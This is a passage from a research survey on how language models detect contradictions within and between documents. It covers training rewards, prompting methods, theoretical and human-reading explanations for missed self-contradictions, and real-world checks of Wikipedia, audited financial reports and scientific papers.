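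The reward did little to make the answers more consistent either. Consistency rose from 75.7% to 76.2% for Llama and from 73.2% to 74.5% for Qwen. Most of the improvement had come earlier, when the models learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Skipping sentences may therefore cause some missed contradictions and changed answers, but these results give little reason to think it is the main cause.

Even Llama's small gain may not be due to coverage itself. The coverage reward increased the average length of its answers from 486 to 809 words, so the extra reasoning could have helped regardless of how many sentences it mentioned.

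However, the experiment may underestimate the value of careful reading, because it rewards the model for mentioning sentences, not for comparing them. A model could cover a 38-sentence document by summarizing it in a few ranges of sentences without comparing the two that conflict. Rewarding comparisons would test the explanation more directly. Chen and colleagues also trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might make better use of wider coverage.

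Other results from the same study suggest that training improved the models' judgment more than their search. Llama's false-alarm rate fell from 52% after the imitation stage to 42% with only the format and accuracy rewards, and adding the coverage reward did not lower it further. On contraDialog, a test of sentence-level contradictions, the fully trained Llama reached 78.2% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the untrained model with chain-of-thought prompting. This 26-point gain is more than twice the 11-point gain on ContraDoc, which presumably requires more searching.

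Telling the untrained Llama to consider the document "sentence-by-sentence" changed accuracy and F1 by less than a point, but raised consistency on the yes/no question from 58.5% to 64.2%. According to Chen and colleagues, the model often failed to follow the instruction strictly.

### Removing the evidence and asking again

Tan and colleagues tried to improve the evidence that models quote. In their redact-and-retry method, they prompt the model to judge whether a document contradicts itself and to quote the conflicting sentences. If the model answers "yes", a program deletes those sentences and prompts it again with the shortened document, repeating until the model answers "no".

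For example, suppose a town guide contains these five sentences:

1. The bridge opened in 1931.
2. The museum closes on Mondays.
3. The weekly market takes place on Monday.
4. When the bridge opened in 1934, the ferry stopped running.
5. The station is ten minutes from the river.

The model first answers "yes" and quotes sentences 2 and 3, which do not actually conflict. The program deletes them, and the model answers "yes" again, this time quoting sentences 1 and 4. Only sentence 5 remains, so the third answer is "no". The program then lists the four quoted sentences in a final prompt, called a filter, and has the model pick out the ones that are really inconsistent. Ideally, the model keeps only sentences 1 and 4.

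The method can recover from a bad first guess, but not from a first answer of "no", which makes it stop immediately. It could also accidentally delete half of a contradiction. For example, if the model had first quoted sentences 1 and 2, no remaining sentence would have contradicted sentence 4.

With the standard filter, which must keep at least one sentence, the method always retains the first verdict. Recall and the false-alarm rate therefore cannot change. This is clear from GPT-4o's results on ContraDoc, which also include two other methods that Tan and colleagues tested:

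| Method | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged | Contradictory documents with planted sentence quoted | Sentences quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% | 2.1 |
| Redact-and-retry, no filter | 76.3% | 39.9% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| Redact-and-retry with filter | 76.3% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 2.3 |
| Repeated sampling | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% | 3.0 |
| Self-criticism | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% | 2.1 |

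Without the filter, GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence in about 44 more documents, but a user would have had about three times as many sentences to check. With the filter, the list was shorter, but the gain fell to about 16 documents. The benefit for Llama 3.2 90B is unclear. Its evidence hit rate fell slightly among all contradictory documents, from 41.2% to 40.8%, but rose among correct "yes" answers, from 66.9% to 70.7%. Recall did not change, so the two rates should have moved in the same direction, and at least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

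Tan and colleagues introduced evidence precision, the share of quoted sentences that are planted. Among GPT-4o's correct "yes" answers, it rose from 34.9% to 38.3% with the filtered method. These scores understate how well the model found the evidence, because the prompt asks for mutually contradictory sentences but only the planted sentence counts as correct. A model that quoted exactly the right pair would score 50%.

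Another measure, evidence recall, is the share of planted sentences that the model quotes, whereas the evidence hit rate here requires quoting all of them. To distinguish the two, Tan and colleagues joined pairs of ContraDoc documents to make 224 documents with two contradictions each. With one request, GPT-4o flagged 87.7% of these documents but never quoted both planted sentences. With redact-and-retry, it quoted both in 35.1% of the documents without the filter, but in only 5.4% with it. One request usually produced a single pair of sentences, so a model that finds one contradiction may have missed others.

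A second version of the filter could reject all the sentences and change the verdict to "no". With GPT-4o, 47% of these changes corrected a mistake and 53% introduced one. The filter received only the quoted sentences, so it may have lacked the context needed to judge them.

### Voting and second looks

The other two methods did change GPT-4o's verdicts. In repeated sampling, the model answers several times with some randomness, and the majority verdict counts. Compared with a single request, this raised recall from 76.3% to 78.7% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 39.9% to 29.7%. A majority vote removes only errors that do not recur in most answers, so many of GPT-4o's false alarms seem to have been unstable, while most of its correct detections recurred.

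In self-criticism, the model rereads the document with its earlier answer and revises the answer unless it is very confident. This reduced GPT-4o's false-alarm rate by more than half, to 14.4%, but also lowered recall to 67.0%. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.5%. These rates are close to those Liu and colleagues found for the much newer GPT-6 Sol, though the prompts differed.

Neither repeated sampling nor self-criticism worked for the weaker Llama 3.2 90B. Repeated sampling increased its false-alarm rate from 25.4% to 33.9% without improving recall. Self-criticism cut recall from 61.6% to 26.7% and accuracy from 68.1% to 57.7%. These methods seem to help only when the model is good enough at recognizing its own mistakes.

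A separate check can also help with longer texts. Ahuja and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a second request, to verify the plot holes it had reported in stories. On the longer stories, full success rose from 35% to 50%, probably because the check rejected false reports. Always answering "no error" would still score slightly higher, at 51%. On the short stories, where the model had already matched human readers, full success rose by only one percentage point.

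Combining different models was less useful. Liu and colleagues tested this on ContraDoc documents and a set of reasoning chains, some of which were contradictory. A majority vote of three decision models was less accurate than the best of the three alone. Passing that model's least confident verdicts to another decision model also lowered accuracy. The models tended to make the same mistakes, and voting cannot correct mistakes that the models share. Of the items that either the best decision model or GPT-6 Sol got wrong, both got about half wrong.

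### Longer reasoning

Models that reason at length do not consistently detect contradictions better. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a counterpart without the same training in extended reasoning, on ContraDoc. As with chain-of-thought prompting, the main difference was that R1 answered "yes" more often when asked whether a document contradicted itself. Judging by the models' accuracy and F1 scores, R1 flagged about 76% of the contradictory documents and 37% of the consistent ones, compared with 42% and 8% for V3. R1 was somewhat more accurate on this yes/no question, at 69.6% compared with 66.7%, but V3 was slightly ahead when the models also had to quote the right evidence, at 64.9% compared with 63.1%.

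Ahuja and colleagues' results on plot holes also suggest that models need more than the chance to consider every sentence. On average, o3-mini used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens at low effort and more than 5,000 at high effort, the latter roughly five times the length of the stories. At high effort it could have discussed every sentence several times, yet it fully succeeded on fewer of the short stories than at low effort.

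Much of this reasoning may not need to be written out. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained a model to replace some of its written reasoning with numerical representations that it feeds back into itself. On detecting plot holes and planning book chapters, the method achieved 69% to 96% of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning and shortened the final reasoning by 77% to 92%. For plot holes, the reward depended only on whether the yes/no answer was correct, so the model could improve without being rewarded for mentioning more sentences.

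### Dividing up the text

Splitting a text into parts changes how much the model must search at once. Sami and colleagues retrieved pairs likely to contradict each other and verified them separately. They report F1 scores of 84% to 92% on three collections, compared with at most 34% for whole-document prompting.

Skipped text is a more convincing explanation for missed contradictions when a collection is too large for the model to read in full. In the test by Qi and colleagues, agents had to open or search 320 passages of software documentation. One agent running Claude 5 Sonnet used the open and search tools about 131 times per collection, so it could not have opened even half of the passages in full. If it had opened 131 at random, it would have had about a 17% chance of seeing both sides of a given contradiction. It found 10.6% of the contradictions. Eight agents used the tools about 98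 times each, or about 784 times in total, and found 57.5%.

In a smaller test with 160 passages, sharing findings helped too, but much of the improvement came from adding more agents. One agent running Qwen3.5-9B found 4.1% of the contradictions. Four agents working independently found 8.1%, and four that could search each other's findings found 10.0%. With 128 agents sharing findings, the rate reached 50.9%. The scoring did not penalize false reports, so some of the gain from larger groups could have come from more guessing.

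How the agents shared information also mattered. Two other systems sent the whole group's output to every agent, and neither found more than 7% of the contradictions at any group size. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the growing amount of text each agent had to read.

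## Proposed explanations and how they fare

Two results need explaining. Models missed far more self-contradictions than cross-document contradictions when they had to search a set of documents. But when researchers supplied the candidate pairs, models recognized self-contradictions about as often as cross-document ones, or more often.

The first result has at least five possible explanations. Models may have too many pairs to compare, overlook conflicts between nearby sentences, read a single text as coherent, set a high threshold for answering "yes", or have learned from the wrong kind of examples. Nobody appears to have tested any of these by changing one feature of the documents and nothing else, so most of the evidence is indirect.

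### Too many pairs to compare

Models may miss a contradiction in a long document because they fail to compare every pair of statements, and only one pair among hundreds may conflict. If so, they should do better when someone narrows the search, and two studies support this. When Li and colleagues pointed out one half of each contradiction in ContraDoc, GPT-4 found the other half 77.2% of the time. The models that Hossain and Karmaker tested were also much better at classifying a supplied pair than at finding a conflicting one.

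However, finding contradictions between documents requires the same kind of search, usually over more pairs of sentences. Ten documents of five sentences each contain 50 sentences, which form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Each document contains 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, so 100 pairs are within documents and the other 1,125 are between documents. A search only for contradictions within documents could therefore skip about 92% of the pairs.

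When documents have the same number of sentences, there are more sentence pairs between documents than within them, even with only two documents. Two documents of five sentences each have 20 pairs within them and 25 between them. With d documents of s sentences each, the number of pairs between documents divided by the number within them is (d − 1) × s / (s − 1).

Gokul and colleagues planted both kinds of contradiction in the same kind of document set, so the number of pairs to compare cannot explain why models missed more self-contradictions. A model that compared a random half of all pairs would encounter half of the contradictions of either kind, and a model that checked one document at a time would have an advantage on self-contradictions. A model would miss more self-contradictions only if it concentrated on pairs between documents, and the cause would then be its choice of pairs rather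 than their number.

Having more sentence pairs to compare doesn't always make self-contradictions harder to detect. In ContraDoc, GPT-4 did about as well on documents of more than 1,500 tokens as on those of up to 500, even though the longer ones have roughly nine or more times as many pairs. Weaker models did worse as stories got longer, so having to search more text probably accounts for some missed contradictions, but it affects detection both within and between documents.

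### What an attention layer can match

Current language models also have a built-in way of comparing pairs. They are transformers, neural networks made of stacked layers, each containing several attention units. For each element of the input, such as a word, an attention unit scores every other element and gathers information mainly from those with the highest scores. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved what a single such layer can and cannot match.

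The input in the simplified task is a list of N whole numbers. In the pair version, the layer must mark each number that can be added to another number in the list to give a multiple of a fixed number M. If M is 10 and the list is 3, 7, 4, 2, the layer should mark 3 and 7, because they add up to 10. In the triple version, it must mark each number that can be added to two others to give a multiple of M.

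One attention unit can solve the pair task for a list of any length. It needs only three values to represent each number in the comparison, and the precision of those values has to grow only slowly with the length of the list. The proof uses this score for each pair:

score = c × cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ) / M)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the sum is a multiple of M. Because c is a large constant, the unit gives almost all its weight to matching numbers. When a number has no match, the weight goes to an extra blank element.

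The triple task is much harder. Sanford and colleagues proved that, for long enough lists, a single layer cannot solve it if

m × p × H ≤ cN / log log N

Here m is the number of values that represent each element in a comparison, p is their precision in bits, H is the number of attention units in the layer, and c is a small constant, different from the one above. The layer must therefore grow almost in proportion to the length of the list.

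The proof relies on a known limit on communication. Suppose two people each have a list of n yes/no entries and want to know whether both lists have a "yes" in the same position. In the worst case, they must exchange at least n bits to find out. Sanford and colleagues showed that a small layer able to solve the triple task would let them find out with fewer than n bits, which is impossible. The proof does not depend on any unproved assumption about how long computations take.

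Sanford and colleagues only conjecture that a similar limit applies to real models, which have many layers. They also describe easier versions of the triple task. Two layers are enough if two of the three numbers are next to each other, and one layer of modest size is enough if all three are close together.

The pair result suggests that the number of pairs is not an obstacle in itself, since one layer can compare them all at once. But it does not prove that models can find contradictions. The theorem allows unlimited computation on each element before the comparison, and judging whether two statements conflict is more complicated than checking whether two numbers add up to 10. The theorem also shows only what a layer could compute with the right settings, which training may not produce.

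The theorem does not distinguish between contradictions within one document and contradictions between documents. The result about triples might explain why models miss conditional contradictions, which require combining three statements, but the conditional items that Gokul and colleagues created are too unreliable to test this.

### Closeness in the text

Self-contradictions may be hard to detect because the conflicting statements are close together, not because they share a document. In ContraDoc, GPT-4 found more contradictions when the conflicting statements were farther apart. Most of the models that Gokul and colleagues tested did at least as well when conflicting documents were far apart as when they were close together. In two of their published examples of self-contradictions, the altered sentence directly follows the original.

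If closeness were the main cause, models should find contradictions between neighboring documents almost as hard to detect as self-contradictions. The published figures allow a rough test, assuming the placement results cover only contradictions between documents. With the basic prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet detected 56.7% of these overall, and its rate was 18.8 points higher when the documents were far apart than when they were close together. Its rate for nearby documents was therefore at least 37.9% (56.7 − 18.8), or about 47% if the two placements were equally common, compared with 21.0% for self-contradictions.

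With chain-of-thought prompting, placement changed the detection rate by only 0.7 points, so the rate for nearby documents was at least 82.4%, compared with 45.4% for self-contradictions. Closeness between documents might explain part of the gap with the basic prompt, but almost none of it with chain-of-thought prompting.

This test doesn't cover very short distances. Even when two conflicting documents are next to each other, other sentences usually separate the conflicting statements, but in two of the printed self-contradictions there is nothing between them. ContraDoc has contradictions within single sentences, and GPT-4 did worst on these, but they also differ from the other contradictions in type and in how Li and colleagues planted them.

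A better test would put the planted paragraph either directly after the original sentence or at the end of the same document. If models found the contradiction at the end of the document as easily as one between documents, closeness would explain the gap. If they still missed it, the explanation would have to be some other feature of the single document.

### Surprising words

One reason closeness might matter is that a language model is constantly predicting the next word, and recent words strongly influence its predictions. The surprisal of a word measures how unexpected it is:

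surprisal(w) = −log P(w | C)

P(w | C) is the probability the model gives to word w after context C. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10.

*Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* (Shi, Hauer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether surprisal rises when one sentence contradicts another. The researchers put each pair of sentences into the form "Since [first sentence], therefore [second sentence]" and gave it to four open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They then averaged the surprisal of the content words in the second sentence and classified the pair as contradictory if the average was above a threshold.

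Half of the pairs in each test were contradictory, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy was 62% to 64% on pairs from the collection by Bowman and colleagues. A random contradictory pair had higher surprisal than a random non-contradictory pair 67% to 70% of the time. The models' predictions therefore contain a weak signal of contradiction, even when nobody asks about it.

Accuracy was much higher, at 83% to 100%, on simple factual statements such as the names of capital cities. This is weaker evidence of contradiction detection than it seems, because the contradictory sentences were also false. A model can assign a low probability to "The capital of Malta is Brasília" without reading another sentence first. Accuracy fell when Shi and colleagues swapped the sentences, so that a true statement contradicted the false one before it.

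Linking two sentences with "since… therefore" helped the model use the first one. In one example, the surprisal of "Valletta" in the correct statement that Malta's capital is Valletta was 0.16 with no earlier sentence. It rose to 2.5 when the false statement that the capital is Brasília came first, and to 12.8 when "since… therefore" linked the two statements.

Repetition made surprisal a weaker signal of contradiction. A Llama model gave "kitchen" a low surprisal in "John is in the kitchen" even after the sentence "John is not in the kitchen". In another example, "kitchen" also had a low surprisal after a statement that John was in the bedroom, but the same model correctly identified this second pair as contradictory when asked directly. A model can therefore recognize a contradiction even when the surprisal is low.

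This could help explain why a contradiction is hard to flag when the second sentence nearly copies the first. In the Tyler Scott example, the denial repeats most of the sentence before it. But the planted document about Apple Remote Desktop also repeats most of the original document's opening sentence, so repetition alone would affect contradictions both within and between documents. Shi and colleagues tested only adjacent sentences and did not vary whether they came from one document or two. They also did not test whether models use surprisal when answering questions about contradictions.

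### A single text read as coherent

A model might take a conflicting sentence within a document for a correction, an exception or an elaboration, while a boundary between documents might prompt it to compare the documents. Human readers make a similar distinction because they usually expect the sentences of a text to fit together. If a leaflet says that a museum opens every day and then that it closes on public holidays, most people will treat the second sentence as an exception, but the same two sentences in different leaflets may look more like a disagreement.

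This explanation fits both main results. In pair verification, the model receives the two passages side by side, without the rest of their documents, so even a self-contradiction looks like two texts to compare. Any disadvantage from the passages sharing a document should then shrink or disappear.

There is very little direct evidence for this explanation. The conclusion Gokul and colleagues draw from their results describes the gap but does not identify its cause. The obvious test is to split a self-contradictory document in two, adding only a title for the second half. Researchers could also join two conflicting documents into one. Nobody appears to have published either test.

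Models do explain conflicts away. According to Sami and colleagues, earlier work found that models confidently choose one side of a conflict instead of reporting it. In their own study, GPT-5.1 often rejected a real contradiction because it classified the two clauses as applying to different situations. But most of the contradictions it rejected in the government collection were between documents, so models explain away conflicts between documents as well as within one.

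Tests with surrounding text also give this explanation only limited support. When Sami and colleagues added the five clauses on either side of each passage, GPT-5.1 missed only a few more contradictions in the government collection and no more in the university one. It might have missed more if reading a passage in its document made contradictions seem harmless. However, the added text was much less than a whole document, and the model was still given the two passages as a pair.

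Models also report contradictions that don't exist. They have flagged a character's bluff as a plot hole and reported conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec that a nearby exception resolved. A model that assumed too readily that a text was coherent would make fewer of these mistakes, so a general tendency to read documents as coherent is not enough to explain the errors. That tendency could still play a role, since the same model could miss real contradictions in some passages and report false ones in others.

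### Contradictions that people miss

People also miss contradictions within a single text. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many did not notice the conflict. When recalling the text later, these readers often left out one or both of the statements, or explained the contradiction away.

Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with a model of reading comprehension. In this model, readers normally give important statements more weight and form an overall interpretation of the text. Readers who miss a contradiction give these statements too much weight, and trust their interpretation or prior beliefs more than the text.

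People can miss contradictions even when told to look for them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein asked readers to search for contradictions between adjacent sentences. Some readers missed them but still rated their own comprehension as high. This happened more often when the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text than at the end of a shorter one.

Readers may register a conflict without being aware of it. In *Text validation*, Singer and colleagues (2023) used stories in which a later sentence conflicted with an earlier detail. People read the conflicting sentence more slowly, but others who were asked to judge whether such sentences were consistent with the story missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the conflicting sentences into explicit questions in a third experiment, people did about as well on the inconsistent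 items as on the consistent ones, which suggests that they had remembered the earlier detail but not used it.

Language models loosely resemble human readers in this respect. A contradictory word can raise a model's surprisal, just as it can slow a reader down, without either reporting a contradiction. Both also do better when asked directly about the relevant statement.

In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) repeated the consistency judgments with 180 people and 20 stories. In one story, two men watch a card game in a park, and several sentences later one of them wants to return to the chess game. The readers judged every sentence against everything before it. They flagged 57% of the inconsistent sentences and about 4% of the consistent ones.

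Afterwards, the researchers asked what the stories had originally said. For inconsistent stories without pictures, 66% of answers gave the first version, such as the card game, 19% gave the later one, and 12% gave both. Like the readers in the study by Otero and Kintsch, most people recalled only one of the conflicting versions.

#### The same conflict in one text or several

These experiments show that people miss self-contradictions, but they don't show that people miss more of these than contradictions between documents. Showing that requires giving some readers the conflicting statements in one document and other readers the same statements in several. Stadtler, Scharrer and Bromme (2013), in *How Do Readers Explain the Occurrence of Conflicts in Science Texts?*, summarize one such experiment from their own earlier work.

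In that experiment, university students read partly conflicting information about a medical topic, either in one document by a single author or in four documents by different authors. Those who read four documents remembered the conflicts better and were more likely to mention that the matter was controversial. The number of documents mattered only when the authors were described as doctors, not high-school students.

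The researchers then studied how readers explain such conflicts. They gave secondary-school students short passages about cholesterol and asked them to note any conflict. For example, one passage recommended low-cholesterol food as an effective treatment and another contradicted it. Some students saw the passages as one website by one author, and others saw them as separate websites by different authors. Both groups used similar menus to move between the passages.

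Students who had noticed the conflict rated possible explanations for it on a six-point scale. Those who read separate websites gave higher ratings to explanations based on the uncertainty of medical knowledge. The average rating was 3.6 among readers of several expert websites and 2.8 among readers of a single one. Readers of a single website were no more likely than the others to blame the conflict on the author, although Stadtler and colleagues had expected them to be.

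These results support the idea that a document boundary changes how people treat a conflict, but they are weaker evidence about detection. The first experiment measured what readers remembered and wrote afterwards, and the second analyzed only readers who had noticed the conflict. Of the 244 students in the second experiment, 42 failed to identify the conflict, but Stadtler and colleagues do not report how many of those 42 had read one website and how many had read several. That comparison would be the closest human equivalent of the test by Gokul and colleagues.

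Other research on reading suggests opposing effects. A review, *Measuring Multiple Text Integration*, describes a theory in which contradictions between texts make readers pay more attention to who wrote each one, which would help them deal with those contradictions. *More Than (Single) Text Comprehension?* describes reading several documents as more demanding than reading one, because readers must also compare information across documents. That added demand could make contradictions between documents harder to find.

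Frick and Schüler also found that separating the two sides of a conflict can make it harder to notice. In two further experiments, a picture showed the card game while the text mentioned only "a game", so the later reference to chess conflicted only with the picture. People missed even more of these conflicts than of those within the text. Putting conflicting information in different places therefore does not always prompt people to compare it, although a picture is not a separate document.

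When people are given the pair to compare, they seem to find neither kind of contradiction much harder to judge than the other. In *LegalWiz*, human annotators agreed on 96.0% of the pairs from within one document and 94.8% of the pairs from different documents. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of difficulty.

The human studies suggest what might go wrong in language models, but they cannot show that models fail for the same reasons as people. A reader has to remember the earlier statement, whereas a model can refer back to the whole text in its prompt. The effect of separate documents on people also depended on what they believed about the authors, and the example documents from Gokul and colleagues do not name any authors. A model might have learned similar habits from human writing, but only experiments on models could show this.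 Stadtler and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt for such experiments.

### A high threshold for answering "yes"

Some models report a contradiction only when the evidence is strong. Gokul and colleagues describe all the models they tested this way, and most raised few false alarms. A high threshold can explain why a model misses many contradictions both within and between documents. On ContraDoc, GPT-4 flagged far more of the contradictory documents when it also had to quote evidence, so many of its misses on the plain yes/no question came from a high threshold for answering "yes".

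A threshold that is the same for both kinds of contradiction can make an existing difference between them more visible, but it cannot create one. Signal detection theory can separate a model's threshold from its ability to tell contradictory texts from consistent ones. It assumes that each document set produces some evidence for a contradiction, and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds its threshold.

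If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for every kind of set, the distance between contradictory and consistent sets is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage to a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the two kinds of set apart. For Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt, z is 1.23 for the cross-document detection rate of 89.0%, −0.43 for the self-contradiction detection rate of 33.3%, and −1.39 for the false-alarm rate of 8.2%. Its d′ is therefore 1.23 + 1.39 = 2.6 for cross-document contradictions and −0.43 + 1.39 = 1.0 for self-contradictions.

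The same calculation for the other models in the experiment by Gokul and colleagues gives these results. The table leaves out the two small models with the basic prompt because they almost never answered "yes".

| Model | Prompt | d′, cross-document contradictions | d′, self-contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Basic | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Chain of thought | 2.6 | 1.5 |
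| Claude 3 Haiku | Chain of thought | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Basic | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chain of thought | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chain of thought | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The distance is larger for cross-document contradictions in every row, so a high threshold cannot be the whole explanation. A high threshold does explain some other results. Chain-of-thought prompting cut Llama 3.3 70B's detection of cross-document contradictions from 89.0% to 48.8%, but d′ stayed at 2.6. The model still distinguished these sets from consistent ones as well as before, but its threshold for answering "yes" had risen.

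The threshold also affects how large the gap looks. If Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt had flagged half of the consistent sets instead of 8.2%, with the same values of d′, it would have detected almost all the cross-document contradictions and about 83% of the self-contradictions. The gap would have shrunk from 56 points to about 16, but the false alarms would have made the answers nearly useless.

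The calculation assumes that a model uses one threshold for both kinds of contradiction. If a model interpreted the question from Gokul and colleagues as covering only conflicts between documents, its d′ for self-contradictions would be low even if it detected them clearly. The question's wording is therefore a sixth possible explanation, and one of the easiest to test.

### Training data

Models may also have learned to detect contradictions mainly from pairs of separate texts. Bowman and colleagues alone produced 570,152 labelled pairs, whereas ContraDoc has 449 self-contradictory documents. Gokul and colleagues cite the scarcity of large contradiction datasets as a general obstacle. Language models have probably seen some of the labelled pairs, and Shi and colleagues avoided the training portion of the Bowman collection because models might have already seen it.

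If this explanation is right, models should do best on tasks that resemble the labelled pairs, with two texts side by side. Two conflicting documents resemble these pairs more than one long document does, so models should detect contradictions between documents more easily. Pair verification presents both kinds of contradiction as pairs, so self-contradictions should no longer be harder to detect. Both predictions match the main results.

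After Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on self-contradictory documents, it became much better at telling contradictory documents from consistent ones. But more practice would probably help with almost any task. Chen and colleagues did not test the trained models on contradictions between documents, so it is unclear whether the training would narrow the gap or improve detection of both kinds equally.

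Training on labelled pairs also does not guarantee good detection. The small NLI models in *LegalWiz* and in the study by Sami and colleagues learned from such pairs, yet they raised many false alarms or missed conflicts that depended on context. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the models' small size may partly explain these errors.

Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a different result. They suggest that models detect contradictions about emotions less well than factual ones because their training includes more tasks that involve checking facts. They do not test this either. Developers seldom publish the full contents of their training data, so outside researchers usually cannot count the examples of each kind. They could instead train one copy of an open model on self-contradictory documents and another on conflicting pairs of documents, then test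 both copies on both kinds.

### The explanations compared with the results

The table compares the five explanations, and the wording of the question, with the two main results.

| Explanation | More self-contradictions missed when searching document sets | No such disadvantage when researchers supply pairs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many pairs | Does not fit, because more pairs are between documents than within them | Fits, because there is nothing to search for | Helps explain why searching is hard, but not the gap |
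| Closeness in the text | Fits in part, but models still did better on nearby documents than on self-contradictions | Fits, because a supplied pair removes the distance | Nobody has tested adjacent sentences separately |
| A single text read as coherent | Fits | Fits, because the passages appear side by side | No direct test on models; some support from studies of human memory |
| High threshold for "yes" | Does not fit alone, because d′ also differs | Does not predict either result | Explains many missed contradictions of both kinds |
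| Training data | Fits if two documents resemble labelled pairs | Fits, because both kinds have the same format | Training helps, but nobody has compared its effect on both kinds |
| Wording of the question | Fits if models look only for conflicts between documents | Fits, because the question is about a given pair | Untested, but easy to test |

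## Using models to check real documents

Most of the tests described so far used planted contradictions. Someone checking real documents doesn't know how many contradictions there are, and most of the documents may have none. Researchers have used language models to check Wikipedia, company accounts and published scientific papers, and in each case the models found problems that people had missed. The models also raised false alarms, which made up about a sixth of all flags in one study and nine tenths in another.

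### Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system for finding statements that conflict with anything else in the English Wikipedia. CLAIRE takes one short factual statement and searches for passages that might contradict it. A language model reads the results and decides what to look up next, including details that distinguish people or places with the same name. CLAIRE then scores the statement from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent), and a person makes the final decision.

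The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen statements. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these (3.3% of the sample) contradicted another passage. Because CLAIRE probably missed some contradictions, the paper concludes that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts are inconsistent. However, the sample is small, and the 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%.

The 3.3% combines contradictions within one article and contradictions between articles, so it does not show which kind is more common.

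One Wikipedia article dates a French duke's title to 1515, but a table elsewhere dates it 23 years earlier. A fact-checker that stopped at the first supporting passage would miss the conflict. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test widely used in research, 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported by Wikipedia are also contradicted by it.

Semnani and colleagues then built WikiCollide, a test set of 955 Wikipedia statements, of which 331 are inconsistent. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent statement a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Random scores would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. CLAIRE, running on GPT-4o, did best with 75.1%. A simpler system that searched once and made one judgment reached 73.0%.

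Judging from its accuracy and F1, CLAIRE flagged about 86% of the inconsistent statements in the WikiCollide test and 42% of the consistent ones. In the random sample, it wrongly flagged only 21 of roughly 677 consistent statements, or 3%. The false-alarm rates probably differ mainly because WikiCollide contains only statements that another model had already marked as suspicious, although the thresholds for flagging may also have differed. A rate measured on such statements can greatly overstate the rate for ordinary text.

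Many of CLAIRE's false positives came from missing context. It mistook people who shared a name for the same person, compared figures from different years, and treated rounded numbers as conflicts. It also sometimes flagged two people's differing beliefs as a contradiction.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE on average, and seven of the eight reported feeling more confident. The study was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the benefit may be smaller on typical articles. One editor was annoyed by how often the tool was wrong.

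### Financial reports

Audited accounts should contain very few contradictions, because professionals have already checked them. In *Uncovering Inconsistencies and Contradictions in Financial Reports Using Large Language Models* (2023), Deußer, Leonhard and colleagues used GPT-4 to search 30 published, audited German reports. They gave the model groups of similar paragraphs, and professional auditors rated each of the 260 possible contradictions it flagged.

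| Auditors' judgment | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real contradiction | 23 | 9% |
| Ambiguous wording that a reader could take as a contradiction | 75 | 29% |
| No contradiction, but a reasonable flag given the paragraphs supplied | 70 | 27% |
| No contradiction; the model misread a term or lacked subject knowledge | 50 | 19% |
| No contradiction; the explanation was unusable | 42 | 16% |

Precision was therefore only 9%, but another 29% of the flags pointed to wording that the auditors thought worth fixing. Such a tool may be more useful for improving a document than its precision suggests. The study could not measure recall on these reports because nobody knows how many contradictions they contain.

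Deußer and colleagues also planted 68 contradictions in ten other reports. Judging by its F1 scores, GPT-4 found about 30% of the contradictions in one set of five reports and 39% in the other, even when it received only the relevant paragraphs. It found even fewer as the researchers added neighboring paragraphs. The same model had found 93% of contradictions between pairs of single sentences from financial documents. The planted contradictions were probably harder to find, since some required arithmetic or outside knowledge. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

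### Scientific papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, including contradictions but also wrong formulas, miscalculations and incorrect cross-references. They prompted the model once to find mistakes and again to reject false reports. The researchers examined 316 possible mistakes flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

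This precision is much higher than on audited accounts, partly because mistakes of some kind are common in these papers. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers it was run on. The 60 papers were all ones in which it had reported a potentially serious mistake, so its precision might be lower on other papers.

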